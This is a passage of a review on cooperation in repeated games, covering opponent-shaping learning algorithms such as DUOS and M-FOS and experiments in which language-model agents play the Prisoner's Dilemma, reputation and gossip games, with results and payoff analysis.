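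Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) removed the need for an agent to know how its partner learns. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, the agent plays many games in a row against a partner that updates its strategy between them. Training maximizes the agent's own total reward over the whole series, so it can discover by trial and error that punishing a learner now makes the learner more cooperative later. The objective is still selfish, but the method needs partners that learn quickly and shapers, the agents that influence them, that learn slowly.

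*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) summarises an account in which the best strategy against an ordinary learner is extortion. When two extorters face each other, the pressure each puts on the other teaches both to cooperate. Agents need to meet both kinds of partner in this account, because ordinary learners draw them away from constant defection and other extorters make them cooperative.

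Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce this, rebuilding the method because the researchers had released no code. Their version learned to shape ordinary learners faster than the original had, but it failed to reproduce the result for a mixed group, scoring 0.035 on a test that required at least 0.5. A fault in the reconstruction could explain the failure, but the mixed-group result is the one that matters most for cooperation.

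### Learning to adapt within a game

Weis and colleagues argue that an agent doesn't need a special shaping method if it trains with varied partners. In their experiment, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the partner 2, so T, R, P and S are 2, 1, 0 and −1. Each game lasts 100 rounds. The agents are small neural networks that remember the whole game so far, and each trains to maximize its own return.

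An agent plays half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed player that reacts to the previous round with randomly chosen probabilities. Nobody tells the agent which kind of partner it has, so it must work this out from the partner's moves.

The learning agents came to cooperate with each other under both training methods tested. One method was A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. In the other, predictive policy improvement, the network learns to predict how games unfold, including the partner's moves. The agent then simulates 15 rounds ahead and favours moves that lead to higher predicted returns.

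Removing the fixed players led to mutual defection instead, as did telling each agent at the start who its partner was, which it otherwise had to infer during the game.

The agents probably did not learn to cooperate from the fixed players. Suppose a fixed player responds only to the agent's last move, cooperating with probability p if the agent cooperated and q if it defected. By cooperating, the agent gives up 1 point now and gains an average of 2(p − q) points in the next round, so it comes out ahead only if p − q is greater than 1/2. For random p and q, that is true of one player in eight. Training with the fixed players therefore rewards defection far more often than cooperation.

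Weis and colleagues propose a three-step explanation and test each step separately. They first trained an agent only against players with fixed strategies. It learned to adapt within a game, identifying its partner's behaviour and switching to the best response without any change to its network.

They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, making it cooperate on unfavourable terms. An agent that adapts to its partner can be extorted for the same reason an ordinary learner can. The new agent earned about 0.9 points a round with predictive policy improvement and about 1.25 with A2C, where mutual cooperation pays 1. When one agent earns 1.25, the other can earn at most 0.5. The irregular play in the A2C games suggests that this agent had found a more complicated way to exploit its particular opponent.

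Finally, they trained two extorting agents against each other. Both became more cooperative, within each game and over training. The extortion strategies described earlier show why giving way can raise a player's own score. With the usual payoffs, two players who extort with a factor of 3 each get 1 point a round, and either would get 1.91 by cooperating unconditionally while the other kept extorting.

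That incentive doesn't explain what stops either agent from going back to exploiting the other after giving way, and something like this may have happened in some runs. Two A2C extorters at first moved towards cooperation but sometimes fell back to mutual defection, depending on the random starting point. The researchers attribute this to unstable training. They also prove that predictive policy improvement has stable points under certain conditions, but they don't show that cooperation is one of them.

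The agents' limited foresight may also have helped them cooperate. All games have the same known length, so backward induction would lead two rational selfish players to defect throughout. Weis and colleagues chose 100 rounds, assuming that small networks would behave as if the game had no end. The result covers only the two-player repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and larger networks might learn to exploit the last rounds.

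### Searching for the learning rule itself

Lee and colleagues trained the learning rule itself. In their method, DUOS, an agent plays 20-round matches against the same partner and adjusts its strategy after each match. A separate network takes in the agent's own payoffs and strategy, how often each outcome occurred and how the partner behaved after it. The network then outputs how much to change the agent's chance of cooperating after each outcome. The researchers trained this network so that an agent starting from random behaviour would earn as much as possible over 100 matches.

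During training, 40% of DUOS's partners were copies of itself, 40% were ordinary learners, and the rest almost always cooperated or almost always defected. Later rounds of training added opponents that had learned to exploit DUOS. Once trained, DUOS doesn't need access to its partner's payoffs, strategy or learning rule.

With the usual payoffs, DUOS ended up mostly defecting against an ordinary learner but cooperating with other DUOS agents. In games with the learner, both players cooperated in about half of rounds at first, but after 50 matches the learner cooperated in 93% and DUOS in 16%. When the researchers replayed the games with DUOS using its final strategy from the first match, the learner cooperated in only 14% of rounds, so its cooperation in the original games depended on how DUOS's strategy changed over the matches. Two DUOS agents cooperated with each other in 93% of rounds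 overall and in nearly all of them by the end, even when they came from different training runs.

The ordinary learner averaged 0.90 points a round against DUOS, although it could have guaranteed itself 1 by always defecting. The extortion rules of Press and Dyson leave a cooperating partner better off than mutual defection would. DUOS can push a learner below the mutual-defection payoff because the learner improves its strategy against DUOS's current behaviour, which then changes.

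Lee and colleagues also ran a tournament between learning methods. M-FOS chooses the agent's whole strategy for the next match after seeing the partner's latest strategy, while SHAPER is a network that remembers earlier matches. Both had trained only against ordinary learners. The LOLA entry is the version that estimates the partner's strategy. The table gives the row player's average points per round.

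| | LOLA | M-FOS | SHAPER | Ordinary learner | DUOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | – | 1.53 | 1.77 | 2.90 | 2.76 |
| M-FOS | 1.66 | – | 1.42 | 3.88 | 2.00 |
| SHAPER | 1.92 | 1.35 | – | 3.53 | 2.13 |
| Ordinary learner | 2.60 | 1.08 | 1.57 | – | 0.90 |
| DUOS | 2.58 | 1.73 | 1.93 | 3.96 | 2.93 |

DUOS had the highest average against the eight other entrants (2.18), although it scored less than its opponent in six of the eight pairings. As in Axelrod's tournaments, total points decided the ranking. Much of DUOS's lead came from playing the ordinary learner. Against the other seven entrants it averaged 1.93, which was still the best result but far below the 3 points for mutual cooperation. Selfish learners that shape their partners often exploit ordinary learners and may cooperate with copies of themselves, but different shaping methods mostly failed to cooperate with one another. LOLA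 was in all three pairings where both sides averaged more than 2.4.

These results also limit the claim that mutual extortion ends in cooperation. M-FOS agents did almost as badly against their own copies as any entrant did. A version that had also trained against other M-FOS learners averaged 2.99, so extorters seem to need to train against one another before they cooperate.

Two extorters can both do very badly when they meet, as in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other. A driver who swerves gets at least 1 point, and both get 0 if neither swerves. When DUOS, using the rule it had learned in the Prisoner's Dilemma, played SHAPER, both mostly refused to swerve. DUOS averaged 0.07 points and SHAPER averaged 0.27.

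DUOS's objective was not purely selfish, because when it trained against its own copy, each agent received the average of the two agents' returns as its reward. Training therefore favoured a rule that does well when both players use it, even if one agent might do better by departing from it. This makes sense for a developer who expects its agents to meet often and cares about all of them, but it makes the cooperation between copies weaker evidence that selfishness alone leads to reciprocity.

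Lee and colleagues left two other shaping methods, LOQA and Advantage Alignment, out of the tournament because they could not reproduce the published results. LOQA succeeded in one of three runs with the settings in its paper and in none with those in its released code. Advantage Alignment failed in all six runs. Even DUOS did not learn to shape its partner in Coins, where its rule was almost identical to ordinary policy-gradient learning. The researchers think this is because they used a restricted kind of rule for that game.

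### Estimating the partner's interests from one's own

Morri and colleagues' agent, whose switching rule an earlier section described, depends less on shaping and more on what the agent values. Their method is reciprocal Q-augmentation. Let Q(a, b) be the agent's own long-run return when it plays a and its partner plays b. The agent also learns to predict b̂, the partner's response to a. Its cooperative policy maximizes

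Q(a, b) + αQ(b̂, a).

The second term is what the agent would earn if the two swapped places, so the agent can estimate its partner's return without seeing the partner's rewards. In a single round with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, if the agent expects its partner to cooperate, cooperating is worth 3 + 3α and defecting is worth 4. If it expects its partner to defect, cooperating is worth 4α and defecting is worth 1 + α. Cooperating is better in both cases when α is above 1/3. To learn a punishing policy, the agent subtracts the second term instead, which makes outcomes that hurt the partner more attractive.

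The method assumes that both agents have the same actions and rank the outcomes in the same way, though their payoffs may differ. Two agents learned to cooperate when one had payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and the other 9, 7, −2 and −4. The agent must also see its partner's moves and the full state of the game. Morri and colleagues describe the method as needing no access to the partner's policy, but one of their training formulas averages over that policy, so the claim holds only if the agent can use its own prediction of the policy instead.

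Pairs of these agents reached the best joint payoff in all three payoff-table games, while QMIX, an algorithm trained on the sum of both players' rewards, reached it in none. The comparison is hard to interpret because an agent that maximizes that sum has no reason to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so QMIX's failure there suggests a problem with the algorithm or its settings.

The agent's objective is not selfish, because its cooperative policy gives weight to an estimate of the partner's return. The selfish agent in these experiments was the PPO learner. It learned to cooperate, as did the learner that Lerer and Peysakhovich trained against amTFT, but in both cases the partner followed a switching rule that its designers had written. A learner trained against such a partner is rewarded for cooperating but has little chance to learn to punish a defector, so it may be as easy to exploit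 as an unconditional cooperator.

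## Repeated games played by language-model agents

Unlike the learners in the last section, a language model usually starts with some knowledge of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because its training text includes human writing about the game. Its developers also train it to follow instructions helpfully. If it cooperates in a repeated game, it may have worked out that cooperation raises its payoff, it may be imitating what people have written about the game, or it may have a trained habit of being agreeable.

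These explanations predict different behaviour. A model that reasons strategically in its own interest should defect in a single-round game and cooperate when future rounds matter enough. A model that imitates should play famous games better than unfamiliar ones with similar incentives. An agreeable model should cooperate even when cooperation cannot benefit it, and keep cooperating with a partner who exploits it.

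### From one round to many

In an influential early study, *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and other models from 2023 or earlier play many two-player, two-option games for a fixed number of rounds. GPT-4 did well in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, but after its partner defected once, it defected for the rest of the game, as grim trigger would. It became more forgiving when the prompt mentioned that the partner might make mistakes. It did worse in games that require coordination, but improved when the researchers had it predict its partner's move before choosing its own.

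In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared single games with repeated ones. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They prompted each model to maximize its own points and called the options A0 and A1 instead of "cooperate" and "defect". In their Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs T, R, P and S were 3, 2, 1 and 0.

In a single round, every model defected almost always except GPT-4o, the oldest, which cooperated about half the time. The researchers then had pairs of models play repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round, and showed each model the last three rounds. With these payoffs, the average score equals 1 plus the cooperation rate, so the scores imply that cooperation rose from about 10% to 77%. A general tendency to cooperate cannot explain such a large change, at least in the newer models.

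The average scores in the repeated game were 1.82 for GPT-5.2, 1.81 for Claude, 1.77 for both versions of Gemini, 1.75 for GPT-4o and 1.70 for Qwen. A model's score depends on how often it and its partners cooperate. If each model cooperated about as often as its partners did, these scores would correspond to cooperation rates of 70% to 82%.

The models did much worse in two other games with the same chance of continuing. The table shows how much of the possible gain over mutual defection they achieved, and the lowest δ at which grim trigger can sustain full cooperation.

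| Game | Lowest δ for full cooperation | Share of the gain achieved at δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.50 | 77% |
| Public goods game, three players | 0.50 | 33% |
| Traveler's Dilemma, prices from 2 to 5 | 0.25 | 36% |

The Traveler's Dilemma requires less patience than the Prisoner's Dilemma, because undercutting a partner who names 5 gains only 1 point, while each player loses 3 points a round if both then return to the lowest price. A player who responded only to incentives should therefore find it easier to cooperate in the Traveler's Dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it is simple or because it appears so often in their training text. The second possibility would support the view that the models imitate that text, but the Traveler's Dilemma also has four options instead of two, so the comparison cannot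 separate familiarity from difficulty.

The researchers also simulated users switching to whichever models scored best. Across four repeated games, the population then reached 99% of the possible gain on average. Cooperation therefore benefited the people deploying the models, whatever led the models to cooperate.

### Whether the models respond to the horizon

Tewolde and colleagues varied the chance of another round and the number of past rounds the models could see. The table gives cooperation rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, calculated from the average scores. In the reputation conditions, players changed partners every round and saw either a shorter or a longer record of the new partner's past games. The longer record also covered the games of that partner's earlier partners.

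| Chance of another round | Rounds visible | Same partner | New partner, short record | New partner, long record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3 | 86% | 54% | 47% |
| 0.8 | 3 | 77% | 41% | 36% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 84% | 32% | 41% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 85% | 49% | 54% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 85% | 42% | 41% |

With the same partner, cooperation hardly depended on either factor. This is consistent with the folk theorem's reasoning that patience makes cooperation possible, because every setting in the table was patient enough. With these payoffs, cooperation can be an equilibrium from δ = 0.5 and is risk dominant from 0.67. Two rounds of memory are also enough, because at δ = 0.8 a cheater gains 1 point but loses 1.44 over two rounds of punishment.

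The flat rates are still a little surprising, because experienced human players cooperate more as δ rises further above the risk-dominance threshold. With new partners, the models cooperated somewhat less when another round was more likely, the reverse of what one would expect from the incentives.

### The reasons that models state

Most of the models wrote out their reasoning before choosing. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort these texts into 15 kinds of justification, allowing several per decision. Across the study, the most common justifications were maximizing one's own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy. In repeated games and games with reputation, the models also often mentioned influencing the partner's later behaviour or judging whether to trust it. Reciprocity appeared only occasionally, mostly in the reasoning of Claude and the reasoning version of Gemini. Fairness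 and social norms almost never came up.

The models' written reasoning is what one would expect from a self-interested reciprocator, but it is weak evidence of what causes the behaviour. The models were prompted to score as many points as possible, so they might justify any choice in those terms. The versions of Gemini with and without written reasoning both scored 1.77 in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, so written reasoning was not necessary for the result.

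Reasoning can also lead a model to defect. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) examined the reasoning of Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, in a repeated game with the usual payoffs. The model sometimes assumed that its partner would cooperate with probability p, calculated that cooperating earns 3p and defecting earns 4p + 1, and defected. The calculation is correct for a single round, but it leaves out any effect of the choice on later rounds.

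### Generous and extortionate partners

Jung and colleagues tested five open-weight models. Three were reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Olmo-3-7B-Think), which write a long chain of thought before answering. The other two, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and gemma-3-12B-it, were instruction-tuned models. Each played 30-round games against the kinds of generous and extorting programs that students had played against in Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski's experiment.

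The researchers measured how much more often a model cooperated with the generous programs than with the extorting ones.

| Player | Extra cooperation with generous partners (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Students in the earlier experiment | 34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 33 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 2 |
| Two instruction-tuned models, average | −3 |

Jung and colleagues also compared how often a model cooperated after mutual cooperation and after its partner had exploited it. After being exploited, the reasoning models cooperated 49 points less often and Gemma 14 points less often, but Llama cooperated 28 points more often. Llama's behaviour, which they call "passive compliance", fits the agreeable habit well.

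However, treating the two kinds of partner differently doesn't necessarily benefit a player. As an earlier section showed, always cooperating earns a player the most against both a generous program and an extorter with a fixed rule. A perfectly informed selfish player would therefore score zero on the first measure. Qwen and DeepSeek either failed to discover that always cooperating was best or punished unfair treatment, as the students may have done. Their scores show that they cooperated conditionally, but not that they did so out of self-interest.

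The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt reminding the model that the best move for one round may not give the highest total. The gap between Qwen's cooperation with generous programs and with extorters rose from 53 to 80 points. Qwen kept cooperating with generous programs, while its cooperation with extorters still collapsed quickly. The reminder did not make Llama distinguish between the two. So Qwen could reciprocate more than it normally did, and its usual failure came partly from considering only the current round. Even with the reminder, it did not find the most profitable response to an extorter.

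In a separate test with ten-round games, the models did not reliably follow the human pattern of cooperating at first and defecting near the end. Cooperation often broke down irregularly, with scattered defections early in a game, so it is hard to tell whether the models were reasoning backwards from the last round.

### Strategies that models write in advance

A model can also write a complete strategy before the game instead of choosing each move. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) used this method with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models (2.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro), in a study that extends work by Willis and colleagues. For each of three prompt styles, each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies and turned them into programs. The programs then played 1,000-round matches with the usual payoffs.

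The aggressive and cooperative programs reveal little about what a model would choose to do, because the instructions asked for those attitudes. The neutral programs are more informative, and the table shows how often they cooperated when the prompt described the game directly and there was no noise.

| Model | Neutral with neutral | Neutral with aggressive | Aggressive with neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
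| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 28.7% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.9% | 63.0% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 88.3% | 2.4% | 2.3% |

The neutral programs cooperated with aggressive ones almost exactly as often as the aggressive ones cooperated with them. The difference was 0.1 percentage points, or about one round in 1,000, which is what tit-for-tat's cooperative first move would produce. These are averages over many programs, so some may work differently, but the models' default strategies were clearly reciprocal. This supports imitation at least as much as reasoning, because tit-for-tat is the most famous strategy in the literature the models trained on.

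Zúñiga Bolívar also simulated populations of 12 players in which successful attitudes spread until only one remained. When each attitude started with four players, the aggressive one won 2% to 27% of the time without noise, depending on the model and prompt, compared with the third expected by chance. When each move had a 10% chance of being reversed, it won more often in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, and up to 40% of the time. When eight of the 12 players started out aggressive, the aggressive attitude won 12% to 65% of the time without noise and 52% to 77% with it. Errors thus weaken reciprocity in these programs, as they weaken tit-for-tat.

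Gemini 2.5 Flash's programs were the most favourable to aggression overall, and GPT-5.4 Mini's were the least. The difference may come from how the companies train their models, but each model also wrote its own code, and Google's two models differed considerably from each other. The study's results also conflict with later simulations of hundreds of agents by Willis and colleagues, which found that newer models made outcomes worse for the group. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether the size of the population or the way strategies spread explains the different results.

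### Comparison with people

If models imitate people closely, they should cooperate under the same conditions. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, compared nine open-weight models with data from a large human experiment. In each round, every player in a network chose one option to play against all its neighbours. A player got 10 points for defecting against a cooperating neighbour, 7 for mutual cooperation and nothing otherwise. The researchers called the options GREEN and BROWN to make the models less likely to recognise the game.

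The models differed widely, and llama4:16x17b came closest to the human average. Cooperation among its agents fell over the early rounds and then levelled off, as it did among people. On a regular grid, where each player had four neighbours, its agents cooperated 29% of the time, compared with 37% for people.

The individual agents were less like people. The standard deviation of their cooperation rates on the grid was 7 percentage points, compared with 17 for people. In a less regular network, the agents' spread was closer to that of people, but simulated players who cooperated at random, at the average human rate, still reproduced the range of human behaviour better than the model's agents did.

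The agents also followed different rules from people. People responded to how many of their neighbours had cooperated, and their response depended on whether they had just cooperated or defected themselves. After defecting, the model's agents on the grid responded to their neighbours in the opposite direction from people. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players improved the match in some respects but did not correct this. A similar overall level of cooperation is therefore poor evidence that a model reciprocates as people do. The model may still be imitating what people write about the game, which may differ from how they play it.

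Two of the nine models were "abliterated" versions of Llama, modified to weaken the effects of their safety and helpfulness training. They cooperated at consistently different rates from the originals, so this training seems to affect cooperation.

### Reputation and gossip

Direct reciprocity fails when the same partners seldom meet again. Agents may still cooperate if they treat a partner according to how that partner has treated others, which biologists call indirect reciprocity. The models in Tewolde and colleagues' study were poor at it. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 77% with a fixed partner to 41% when partners changed and each player saw the new partner's record, and to 36% when players saw a longer record.

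A longer record should help in theory, because a player who sees only that its new partner defected cannot tell whether the partner was cheating or justly punishing a cheater. But the models seemed to handle the extra information badly. Across the reputation games, they defected 80% to 100% of the time against a player who had defected in the last round. They also cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated than with one who had no record, so they were not rewarding good behaviour.

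The small models that Jung and colleagues tested did respond to reputation in one-round games. The reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with highly rated partners than with poorly rated ones, and the instruction-tuned models 37 points more often. Telling the models that future partners would see their choice raised cooperation by 12 points in the reasoning models and 4 points in the instruction-tuned models. A selfish player has reason to cooperate when future partners will see its choice, but should defect when nobody will find out. The reasoning models cooperated in 60% of control games that gave no information about the partner's reputation, so the incentive to protect their own reputation explains only part of their behaviour.

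Agents often have no reliable record of past choices and depend on what others tell them. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied this with the exchange of favours described earlier, where giving costs c and brings the recipient a larger benefit b. Here the players change roles and partners after each round, and no pair meets twice. If only the two players involved know what happened, a selfish player never gives. If everybody can see past choices, giving can be an equilibrium when δ is at least c/b, because the giver loses c now and gets b in the next round. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, δ must be at least 1/3.

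Public gossip can replace direct observation. After each round, the recipient tells everyone how the giver behaved, and players refuse to help anyone reported for refusing help without good reason. If recipients tell the truth, the same δ is enough to sustain cooperation. Universal defection remains an equilibrium, and recipients might lie or say nothing useful.

Without gossip, a selfish player in this game has no reason to give. In that condition, among chat models, which answer without a long chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never gave, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave 8% of the time, and GPT-4o Mini gave 36%. Zhu and colleagues found that reasoning models followed the incentives more closely, giving when a good reputation would bring help later and refusing when it would not. This is some of the better evidence for strategic reasoning, because the models' behaviour changed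 with the incentive.

The researchers then let agents write gossip in any of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Cooperation improved across the eight models they tested, and the groups gradually stopped helping persistent defectors. Agents could also compare the gossip with their own experience, which limited the damage from false reports. Simple good-or-bad labels did not fully replace the written judgements. In some versions, the researchers also explained in the prompt which strategies were in equilibrium. Results from those versions can show that a model applies a strategic argument it is given, but not that it would find the argument itself.

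### Training one model to steer another

The studies so far kept the models' parameters fixed during play. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small instruction-tuned model, to maximize their own payoffs in 20-round games. Like the selfish learners in the previous section, two ordinary learners ended in mutual defection, averaging 1 point a round, so any agreeable habits the model had did not survive training.

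The researchers then let one copy, the shaping agent, influence how the other learned. The ordinary learner changed its strategy after every game, while the shaping agent did so only after every five. The shaping agent's prompt listed how often each outcome had occurred so far, so it could track its partner's learning. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, it learned to lead the ordinary learner into a pattern it could exploit. In Stag Hunt and a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma designed to favour cooperation, it steered both players towards the better outcome.

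The agents chose each move with a single word and wrote no reasoning, so training on repeated interaction was enough to produce strategic influence. The study covers only one small model, and larger models may respond differently. The results suggest that companies could make their agents less cooperative by training them to maximize their own returns, even if the original models were agreeable.

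### Tests that separate the explanations

Single games are the clearest test of whether a model cooperates out of an agreeable habit. In Tewolde and colleagues' study, the newer models defected in these games, while GPT-4o did not. Playing against an exploiter is another good test, and there Llama-3.1-8B behaved agreeably while Qwen3-8B retaliated. The habit therefore differs between models, and results for an old or small model may not apply to others. Comparing a model before and after its helpfulness training would test the habit more directly than using abliterated versions, because abliteration can change other abilities too.

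Strategic reasoning is harder to separate from imitation. Textbooks recommend defecting in a single round and reciprocating in a long game, so a model that had only absorbed this advice would pass the same tests as one that had worked out the strategy itself. Renaming the options helps, as Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues did with colours, but a model can still recognise the game from its payoffs. The models' weaker play in the Traveler's Dilemma is evidence against pure strategic reasoning, while the reasoning models' response to incentives in Zhu and colleagues' gossip games is evidence for it.

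A better test would use a game in which the usual advice to cooperate in repeated games is wrong. Suppose the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, the chance of another round is only 30%, and the model knows that its partner plays grim trigger. Cooperating throughout is worth 2/0.7 = 2.86 points, and defecting at once is worth 3 + 0.3/0.7 = 3.43. A selfish model that calculates should defect, while one that follows the usual advice should cooperate. The lowest chance that Tewolde and colleagues tested was 70%, at which both kinds of model would cooperate.
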